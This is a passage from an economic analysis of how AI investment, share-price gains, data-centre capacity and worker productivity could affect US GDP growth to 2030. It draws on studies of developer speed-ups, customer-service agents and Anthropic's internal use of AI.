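AI has also made shareholders richer, and they spend some of their gains, which economists call the wealth effect. A household whose pension fund has doubled may save less of its salary or buy a new car. When Furman adds the rise in share prices that came with the AI boom to the data centres in his simulation, the estimated effect on GDP doubles to about 0.6 percent, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage point lower than it would have been.

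The wealth effect could help explain why consumer spending has been so strong, although tax cuts and other fiscal stimulus also helped earlier in 2026. It also means that estimates based on investment alone miss part of AI's contribution, because some of the growth recorded as consumption would not have happened without AI.

Like investment, share prices add to growth only while they are rising. Suppose households spend an extra 3 cents a year for each extra dollar of shares they own. If share prices rise enough to add $5 trillion to household wealth, annual consumption rises by $150 billion, or nearly 0.5 percent of GDP before subtracting imports. If prices then stay at the new level, consumption stays higher but doesn't grow further. Adding another half point to growth the next year would take another $5 trillion gain in wealth.

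This is possible, since share prices can keep rising for years if profits do. But much of the gain so far comes from investors expecting profits that AI companies have yet to make. Good news about AI that investors already expect won't push prices up again.

### Crowding out, inflation and interest rates

Extra spending on data centres can put idle workers and factories to use when an economy has plenty of them, but when it has few, the spending has to draw people and materials away from something else. In November, unemployment was already below the rate CBO considers sustainable, so the US is much closer to the second case.

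Housing has suffered most visibly. Housing investment fell at an annualised rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, and Goldman Sachs expects it to fall by 5.0 percent in the fourth, while AI helps business investment grow by 8.2 percent. The rate on a 30-year mortgage was 7.32 percent in late October. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, whom Lichtenberg quotes, says this is slightly below the average of the past 50 years. But builders reported the fewest visits from buyers in almost 15 years, and Kelly estimates that they will start 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019.

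The swap lowers GDP in the short run because homebuilding uses mostly domestic labour and materials. If $100 of spending moved from houses to data centres, total investment would stay the same, but imports would rise by up to $67 and GDP would fall by the same amount. AI spending may also be displacing other kinds of building. Carpinelli and colleagues note that investment in both housing and non-residential structures fell in 2025 while technology investment surged, though office and factory building can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI.

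The boom also raises the prices of the things it uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that prices have climbed in sectors that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips. Data-centre companies then get fewer servers for their money, so real investment grows more slowly than spending. Other buyers of memory, such as phone and car makers, also pay more. Much of the extra money goes to foreign chipmakers.

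Inflation is well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October on the Fed's preferred measure, and by 3.3 percent excluding food and energy, according to Brown. AI is not the main reason. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributes inflation to soaring energy prices, and the quarterly figures fit that explanation, since inflation jumped to an annualised 5.0 percent in the second quarter and fell to 2.1 percent in the third. But energy can't account for all of it, because prices excluding food and energy rose by 0.3 percent in October alone, a pace of nearly 4 percent a year.

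The Fed has responded by raising interest rates. It raised them by a quarter point in September and paused in October, when two of the twelve voting members wanted another increase, as EconoTimes' *Fed’s 10-2 Rate Hold Keeps December Hike Expectations in Focus* (2026) reports. As of 8 December 2026, its next decision was due the following day. Markets expect another quarter-point increase, which would take the Fed's main rate to between 4 and 4.25 percent, according to Revell's *The Fed is poised to raise rates again* (2026). In *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026), ABC News calls the increase nearly certain and expects the Fed to signal at least one more for 2027. The consultancy RSM made the same forecast in its *Market Minute* (2026), giving "torrid aggregate demand" as the reason.

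Higher rates make mortgages, car loans and business loans more expensive, and they tend to lower share prices. They probably do less to slow AI companies, which hope for very high returns and can pay for much of their building out of profits. So most of the reduction in spending comes from everyone else. Furman's estimates already take this into account, which is one reason they are so small.

The Fed is raising rates even though GDP has grown by only 2.3 percent over four quarters. If energy prices fall, it may be able to stop or even cut rates. But it would have to be much more tolerant of inflation than it is now to allow four years of 4 percent growth from demand alone.

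### Borrowing and a possible slump

AI investment's boost to growth would fade, and could disappear, even if companies kept building at close to today's pace. Goldman Sachs' economists wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom", and they expect AI investment to shrink as a share of GDP.

An actual fall in investment would do more damage, although lower imports would offset part of it. Suppose companies cut annual data-centre spending by $300 billion, two thirds of which had been going to imported chips and servers. Imports would then fall by $200 billion and US output by $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

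Share prices would probably fall at the same time, reducing consumption, and imports would cushion that fall only by their ordinary share of household spending. Furman notes that the Fed's model is roughly symmetric. If the building boom ended and the gains in AI share prices vanished, the economy would lose about the same 0.6 percent of GDP it had gained, but faster. That could cut a year's growth from 2 percent to 1.4 percent, but would not by itself cause a recession.

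Debt could make things worse. If a data centre turns out to be worthless, the company's shareholders lose money. If the company borrowed to build it, its lenders may lose money too, and may then lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A model based on normal times may not capture this effect.

The Bank of England has warned about AI companies' growing use of debt and the high price of their shares. Losses could also spread because some AI companies invest in their own customers. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft, and Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. If one of these customers ran short of money, its supplier could lose both the investment and the sales.

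This does not mean a slump is likely before 2030. Data centres were running near full capacity in early 2026, and Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that renting out a fully used rack of AI chips pays back its cost in about a year. But they point out that the equipment needs replacing often. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, companies could cut their spending quickly by not replacing old chips.

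### Why demand cannot hold growth at 4 percent

Even if investment and share prices kept rising, GDP could grow faster than potential output only until businesses ran out of unemployed people to hire and spare machines to run.

Furman's simulation gives a rough idea of how much slack is needed, since it has unemployment falling by 0.3 percentage point when demand raises GDP by 0.6 percent, or half a point for each percent. Suppose that output starts at potential in 2026, with unemployment at 4.0 percent, and that GDP then grows by 4 percent a year for four years:

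| Growth in potential output (percent a year) | GDP above potential in 2030 (percent) | Unemployment in 2030 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (CBO's forecast) | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Unemployment of 0.2 percent is not possible, because some people are always between jobs. The US last had a rate below 3 percent in 1953. Longer hours or people returning to the labour force could supply some of the extra work, but employers would raise wages and prices long before unemployment fell that far, and the Fed would raise interest rates to stop the increases. If the Fed did nothing, more of the extra spending would go into higher prices and less into output.

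Extra demand can have some lasting benefits. A tight labour market gives people work experience they would not otherwise have had, and the data centres remain after construction ends. Furman thinks AI is also beginning to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the signs debatable. If potential output grows faster, the economy will need more spending to buy the extra output, and AI investment could supply some of that spending without pushing up inflation.

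## How data centres add to productive capacity

An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, but it can add to GDP for years once people start using it. The server and the building around it become part of the country's capital, and the server's contribution to growth depends on the services it supplies each year. The data centres that companies are paying for in 2026 will probably add about half a percentage point to US growth. To get the same contribution every year, companies would have to raise their spending by about 10 percent annually.

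### From spending to growth

Some of each year's spending only replaces equipment that is wearing out, so the calculation starts by subtracting depreciation:

net addition to capital = spending − depreciation of existing capital

The next step is to value the services that this addition supplies in a year. A company that owns its servers pays no rent for them, so statisticians work out what an owner would have to charge a tenant to break even. This is the rental price:

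rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation rate − expected price change)

Suppose a company buys $100 of servers and rents them out for a year. It could have earned perhaps $10 by investing the money elsewhere. The servers lose about $17 of their value because they are a year older, and another $20 because new servers with the same performance have become cheaper. The company therefore has to charge about $47 to cover its costs. If it expected server prices to rise, it could charge less, because the rise would add to the value of its equipment.

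Dividing the value of the extra services by GDP gives the contribution to growth:

contribution to growth = (rental price per dollar of capital × net addition) ÷ GDP

The capital term in growth accounting can be expressed in dollars. If capital earns a third of a $32 trillion GDP, its services are worth about $10.7 trillion a year. Another $107 billion a year in services would raise that total by 1 percent and output by a third of a percent. With hours worked barely growing, nearly all of the increase in services would count as capital deepening.

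### Why chips have to earn more than buildings

Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65 percent of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went into data centres with useful lives of 7 to 40 years, according to the company's remarks in Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. An asset with a six-year life loses on average about 17 percent of its purchase price each year, compared with 5 percent for one with a 20-year life.

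AI chips may not last six years, since constant heat can make them fail early. But Carpinelli and colleagues point out that companies can move older chips to less demanding work instead of scrapping them.

Falling prices make a bigger difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a dollar has bought about 45 percent more AI chip performance each year since 2023, or 49 percent after adjusting for inflation. The same performance therefore costs 31 percent less each year. The 20 percent in the example is lower because memory, cables and networking gear improve more slowly, and because chips' resale value may not fall as fast as these figures imply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of only 7 percent a year. Yet by 2025 Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar.

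Buildings last longer and usually become more expensive to replace, so each dollar invested in them needs to earn much less per year:

| Per $100 of capital | Required return | Depreciation | Expected price change | Yearly rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $10 | $17 | −$20 | $47 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $10 | $5 | +$3 | $12 |

Capital's contribution to growth therefore depends on what companies buy. Moving $100 billion of spending from buildings to servers would add about $35 billion a year in services, or 0.1 percent of GDP, but most of those servers would need replacing within six years.

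### The spending planned for 2026

The six largest US cloud companies planned to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, according to BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for $720–740 billion of that. Their spending in the third quarter was 84 percent higher than a year earlier.

Only part of this spending goes to the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is there, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of global AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022. The calculation below uses a US share of 70 percent and splits the money between equipment and buildings as Alphabet did.

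The calculation also needs a figure for the capital these companies already had. Fitzgerald puts the four largest companies' lifetime capital spending at just over $2 trillion, about $1.5 trillion of it before 2026. Some of that was spent abroad or on warehouses, and much of the older equipment is now worth little. A rough guess is that the cloud companies had $300 billion of servers and $300 billion of buildings in the US at the start of 2026.

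| Billions of dollars | Servers and networking | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending in 2026 | 364 | 196 | 560 |
| Depreciation of existing capital | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| Net addition to capital | 313 | 181 | 494 |
| Yearly services from the addition | 147 | 22 | 169 |
| Contribution to growth (percentage points) | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The guess about existing capital matters less than the other assumptions, because an error of $100 billion in the value of servers would change the result by less than 0.03 point. If only half of the spending were in the US, the contribution would be 0.35 point. If server prices fell by 31 percent a year, as chip prices have, the contribution would be 0.64 point, and if they stopped falling, it would be 0.33 point. Treating all of the spending as data-centre spending makes the figures slightly too high, because some of Amazon's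 spending goes to warehouses.

Much of the equipment bought in 2026 will start operating late that year or afterwards, so a good part of the half point should appear in 2027.

The contribution to growth could be much larger. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a $4.5 million rack of AI chips pays for itself in about a year, based on the rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year that cloud companies were quoting in October 2025. After about $0.2 million in running costs, that is at least $1.43 a year for each dollar invested, compared with an average of about 35 cents in the calculation above. If everything added in 2026 earned that much, it would raise growth by 2.2 percentage points, more than the gap between CBO's forecast and 4 percent.

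The companies' revenue makes this implausible. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. At $1.43 per dollar, that year's spending alone would bring in more than $350 billion a year. But the three largest public clouds took in only about $350 billion over four quarters from all their data centres, including ordinary web hosting and storage, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. The companies use some capacity themselves, and large customers negotiate discounts. Rents are also high because computing is scarce. According to Sevilla (2026), *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Rents should fall if supply catches up. Still, companies may be earning well over 10 percent on their data centres for now, in which case half a point is too low.

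### Why spending has to keep rising

Spending on data centres adds to growth only while it is rising, and the same is true of the services the centres supply. Each year's growth therefore requires another net addition to capital, and as the stock of servers gets larger, replacing old ones takes up more of the budget.

Falling prices help, because the same budget buys more computing each year. The table extends the 2026 calculation to 2030, assuming that GDP before adjusting for inflation grows by 5 percent a year:

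| Spending after 2026 | Contribution from 2026 spending | From 2028 spending | From 2030 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $800 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Stays at $800 billion, and server prices stop falling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rises by 10 percent a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rises by 25 percent a year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Growth of 25 percent a year would be slower than in the past two years, and slower than companies seem to be planning for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, an increase of more than a third. Even so, 25 percent growth would take the six companies' spending to nearly $2 trillion a year by 2030. The four largest had only $62 billion in cash left over after investment in the past year, down 70 percent from the year before. To spend much more, they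 would need much higher revenue or a lot more borrowing.

On the 25 percent path, data centres would add about 0.7 percentage point a year to growth from 2027 to 2030. Official forecasts already include some data-centre investment, so only part of that would be additional. Goldman Sachs also forecasts potential growth of 2.1 percent, and lists weak AI investment among the main risks to that forecast. The same calculation for 2025, when tech companies spent a little over $400 billion, gives about 0.3 point. If forecasters assumed that data centres would keep adding 0.3 point a year, the 25 percent path would add another 0.4, about a fifth of the extra 1.9 points that 4 percent growth requires.

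Even that gain would overstate how much better off Americans would be. Of the $47 a year that $100 of servers has to earn, $37 only makes up for the servers' loss of value. GDP includes the whole $47 because it doesn't subtract depreciation.

### Where the output appears in GDP

The rental price is an estimate of what a data centre's services should be worth. GDP rises by that amount only if someone buys the services for final use, or uses them to produce something else that people buy. Carpinelli and colleagues set out how each kind of sale enters the national accounts:

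| Who uses the data centre | How it counts in GDP |
|---|---|
| A consumer with a chatbot subscription | Directly, as consumption |
| A foreign company using a US data centre | Directly, as an export |
| A government department | Directly, as government spending |
| An AI company training a new model | Directly, as investment in research and development |
| An American firm using AI in its ordinary work | Only through what the firm produces |

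Suppose a law firm starts paying $100 for AI. The AI company's output rises by $100, but so do the law firm's costs. If the firm does no more legal work than before, its value added falls by $100 and GDP doesn't change. If the AI lets the firm do an extra $150 of legal work with the same staff, GDP rises by $150, of which $100 goes to the AI company and $50 to the law firm.

No one has good data on what share of computing goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the share is large, because most firms had only begun to adopt AI when they wrote in January 2026. On that assumption, AI revenue would enter GDP quickly. But if sales shift towards businesses, the gain will depend more on whether those businesses become more productive.

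A single company's spending on computing can include both investment and running costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Computing used to train new models can count as investment, while computing used to answer customers' requests is a running cost.

Statisticians estimate capital services from what companies have installed, without checking whether anyone gained from using it. If American businesses bought $150 billion of AI services and got nothing out of them, the growth accounts could still show capital contributing half a percentage point, but TFP growth would be half a point lower and total growth would be no higher. Conversely, if AI is worth more to its users than they pay for it, the extra value raises TFP.

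### Growth in computing capacity

Computing capacity is growing far faster than the economy as a whole. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may be waiting for Nvidia's next chips, Rubin.

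Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power implies that spending on chips has risen by about two thirds a year. If spending levelled off, the computing power of new chips would still grow by around half each year.

*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li 2026) measures how much work the installed chips can do when running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So the chips a dollar buys may be improving faster than their specifications suggest, at least for running agents.

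Computing can grow at these rates and still contribute only half a point to economic growth because it is a small part of the economy. In the calculation for 2026, the companies' existing US servers supply services worth about $140 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP, so doubling them adds about 0.4 point to growth. The same growth rate would add more only if customers found enough valuable uses for the new computing to raise its share of GDP.

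### Power and grid connections

Companies can order chips faster than they can find sites with the power to run them. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused ones used 50 percent more. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), about double the current amount.

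Electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, according to an earlier IEA projection in w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). This implies little increase in the pace of building. If these data centres used 100 units of electricity in 2025, they used 67 in 2024, an increase of 33. Reaching 300 by 2030 requires use to rise by an average of 40 units a year, only slightly more than in 2025, when companies were spending about half as much. The projection therefore fits flat spending better than spending growth of 25 percent a year. Spending could still rise faster than electricity use if companies replaced old chips with better and more expensive ones, and the IEA may be underestimating demand.

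Companies want to build more data centres, though many of the projects they plan will never be built. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a report on the same IEA outlook, puts the combined power needs of fewer than 100 large AI projects at 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. It also reports that in some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole grid's current peak demand.

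Connecting to the grid can take years. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon. For example, a data centre that agreed to use less power on the few hottest days of the year might not have to wait for a new power line.

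### Chips, equipment and rising prices

A company with a grid connection can still run short of equipment. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips. By November, the agency also cited shortages of memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Factories for this equipment take years to build, so higher spending in 2027 may do little to raise supply before 2029.

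Delays have already affected spending a little. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, which suggests that it expects to need the equipment and wants to be sure of getting it. Large projects are still going ahead. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and that Meta's Hyperion will have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

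For decades a given amount of computing became cheaper almost every year, but shortages can reverse that. Besides the rise in memory prices, Carpinelli and colleagues mention that AI chips have quickly become more expensive. This may be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar is rising by 49 percent a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI's figures also stop at the end of 2025 and leave out the rest of the server, so they would not include most of the recent price increases.

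If equipment prices were 20 percent higher than companies planned for, the $364 billion for US servers and networking in 2026 would buy only what $303 billion would have bought at the planned prices. The contribution to growth would then fall from about 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points.

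## How much AI speeds up work

Data centres will probably add about half a percentage point a year to growth. People using AI would have to close most of the remaining gap to 4 percent by getting more done per hour. Researchers have repeatedly tested how AI affects the time individual tasks take, and their results range from 19 percent more time per task to about 80 percent less.

Some studies report the time AI saves and others report the extra output, which is a larger percentage for the same speedup. If each task takes 20 percent less time, a worker can do 25 percent more tasks in a day (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A 50 percent saving doubles output, and an 80 percent saving multiplies it by five.

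### The early experiments

Economists still often cite four experiments with early generative AI. The results below come from reviews in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026). The sample sizes come from *Generative AI at work*, a set of notes comparing the studies.

| Work | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 14–15 percent more output, 34 percent for novices |
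| Professional writing | 453 professionals | 40 percent less time, 18 percent higher quality |
| Programming | 95 programmers | 56 percent less time |
| Management consulting | 758 consultants | Help on some tasks, harm on others |

The writers and programmers did assigned tasks online. The support agents did their ordinary jobs at a large company, and their gain was much smaller, equivalent to saving about 12 percent of their time. In later field trials, software developers' output rose by 26 percent. The tools in all these experiments are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

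### Software developers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers list tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides which ones they may use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, and tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so it may have been small, but a large time saving is very unlikely.

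The developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. They accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated and spent 9 percent of their time cleaning up AI code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). AI tools in early 2025 could also do much less on their own than today's.

METR started the second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 percent less. Neither difference is statistically significant. The confidence interval for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

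METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

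Gains were modest on the tasks that developers did not hold back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25 percent. We can infer little from these estimates about the tasks that developers held back, where AI may have saved far more time.

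A study at Microsoft had a much bigger sample and newer tools, but it didn't assign the tools at random. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, as Microsoft gave them access to two coding agents. Engineers who took up the agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (batches of changes accepted into a team's software) than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months.

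That is about 19 percent less time per pull request. The 24 percent could understate the total effect of AI, because Microsoft's engineers had already used simpler AI tools for several years, and it excludes any gains from those. It could also overstate the value of the extra work, since, as the three researchers acknowledge, a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. The earlier results they review vary widely. Field experiments found anything from no significant change in pull requests to a clear increase, and studies that tracked AI use directly found increases of a few percent to more than 60 percent.

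Developers report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved adds little value if the dashboard isn't important.

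Even the survey answers about value are probably too high. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

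### Agents in other kinds of work

There are fewer trials outside software, and most involve work that a computer can produce from start to finish. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent and asked them to make advertisements. People working with AI made 50 percent more ads each, or spent a third less time per ad. Their ads had better text but not better images. According to a summary of the paper, the ads also became more alike, a drawback that the number of ads doesn't measure.

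Customer service has moved from assistants that suggest replies to agents that hold the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. About 300 workers supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while about 350 others answered every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter on average, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was eligible to handle. When workers stepped in, they did fairly well if the agent was stuck on a technical problem, but less well if the customer was already angry.

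Less than 10 percent of Alibaba's chats were simple enough for the AI agent. If those chats took about as long as the others, an agent that needed no supervision could have saved workers at most a tenth of their time. The agent also helped indirectly by letting workers concentrate on the other chats. Across all chats, service became faster without much change in quality.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers another Alibaba trial, in which AI assisted the workers instead of talking to customers. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but the number of customers who came back with the same problem did not detectably fall. The tool also seems to have disrupted the best workers' routines.

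Office work is harder to test because so much of it depends on colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates an office where an AI model plays the coworkers and people deal with an inbox, documents and deadlines. With an AI assistant, people met 21 percentage points more of the checks on their work, with an interval of 15 to 27 points. That is a large gain in how much of the work people got right, but it doesn't translate directly into hours saved.

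Which workers save time with AI can depend on the task in ways that are hard to predict. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people edited the design of a social media app. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, but professional designers saved time only on the most complex one, presumably because they could already do the simple edits quickly.

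### What Claude conversations suggest

By far the largest estimate comes from ordinary use of AI. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model, Claude, estimate how long the work in each of 100,000 conversations would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that the average time saving was about 80 percent. Estimated savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to around 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

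Claude's time estimates have some value, even though they are used to judge Claude's own usefulness. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the real times. Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task, but its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic's method leaves out the time users spend on the task outside the conversation. Suppose a 90-minute report takes 18 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80 percent. If the user then spends half an hour checking figures and rewriting paragraphs, the report has taken 48 minutes and the saving is 47 percent. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, so a saving on those tasks would not apply to the rest of their work.

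Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It also scales its estimate up to the whole economy, which requires further assumptions about who uses AI and for what.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

A worker's total saving depends on how much of the week the faster tasks take up:

saving per worker = share of working time spent on tasks done with AI × saving per task

If AI cuts the time a worker spends on certain tasks by 30 percent, and those tasks fill a tenth of the week, the worker saves 3 percent of the week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found the same average saving in Denmark, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

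The best available research on how people use the time they save comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, accounting and teaching. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks. Most of the saved time therefore goes into more work, though that extra work may be worth less than the work they did before.

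Some work exists only because of AI. Around 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new kinds of task because of chatbots when their employer did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17 percent when their employer did promote them. About 35 percent of new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some people who didn't use chatbots also got extra work, including teachers who had to deal with pupils' AI-written homework.

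None of this had much effect on pay or hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users and found average effects close to zero on both. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. Effects were also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large gains.

That is weaker evidence against productivity gains than it may seem. Wages don't have to rise when one worker gets faster, because the employer may keep the benefit or pass it on to customers. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't check output directly. But if workers had become much more productive, we might expect their employers to change how many people they hired, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not. The survey predates the coding agents that developers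 use now, so a 3 percent saving is probably too low for 2026.

Waiting for other people reduces the gain further. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes, and testing. If coding is 30 percent of the work and AI halves the time it takes, the whole job takes 15 percent less time, and output rises by 18 percent. Even if coding took no time at all, output could rise by at most 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7) unless something else sped up. A large increase in new code can also slow reviewers down.

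Firms report little change from AI so far. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, respondents said AI had changed productivity and employment only modestly over three years, and more than 90 percent of firms saw no effect on headcount (TechForge, 2026). But executives may not notice a gain of 1 or 2 percent among everything else that affects their sales.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026) are more positive in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*. They use workers' job descriptions to measure how much firms have learned about producing efficiently, and find that AI investment raises productivity by adding to that knowledge through AI-skilled jobs. This fits the Danish finding that workers report larger benefits where employers encourage chatbots. It also suggests that buying everyone a subscription won't be enough to produce these gains.

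### AI companies as the extreme case

If AI transforms any workplaces early, they should be the companies that make it, because their main product is software, their staff know the tools well, and they can use new models before anyone else. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

That doesn't make its engineers ten times as productive. Code is only one input to research, and when it takes almost no effort to write, people write a lot of code they could have done without.

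Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the extra code is worth, in an analysis published by METR (2026). Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Suppose that code and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results, matter equally to research, and that AI has increased only the code. A standard production function then gives:

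research output = code^½ × other work^½

Kwa estimates that producing eight times as much code multiplies output per researcher by 2.8, the square root of eight. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Both figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa gives several reasons why it may be worth less. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would have done by hand, and might be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. Researchers may also write more code than they need because writing it with AI is fun. If AI code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains has almost no value, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain per researcher to about 1.6-fold. Kwa concludes that the true gain is probably more than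 twofold, but others at METR disagree.

Another approach is to measure how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

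*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they guess AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

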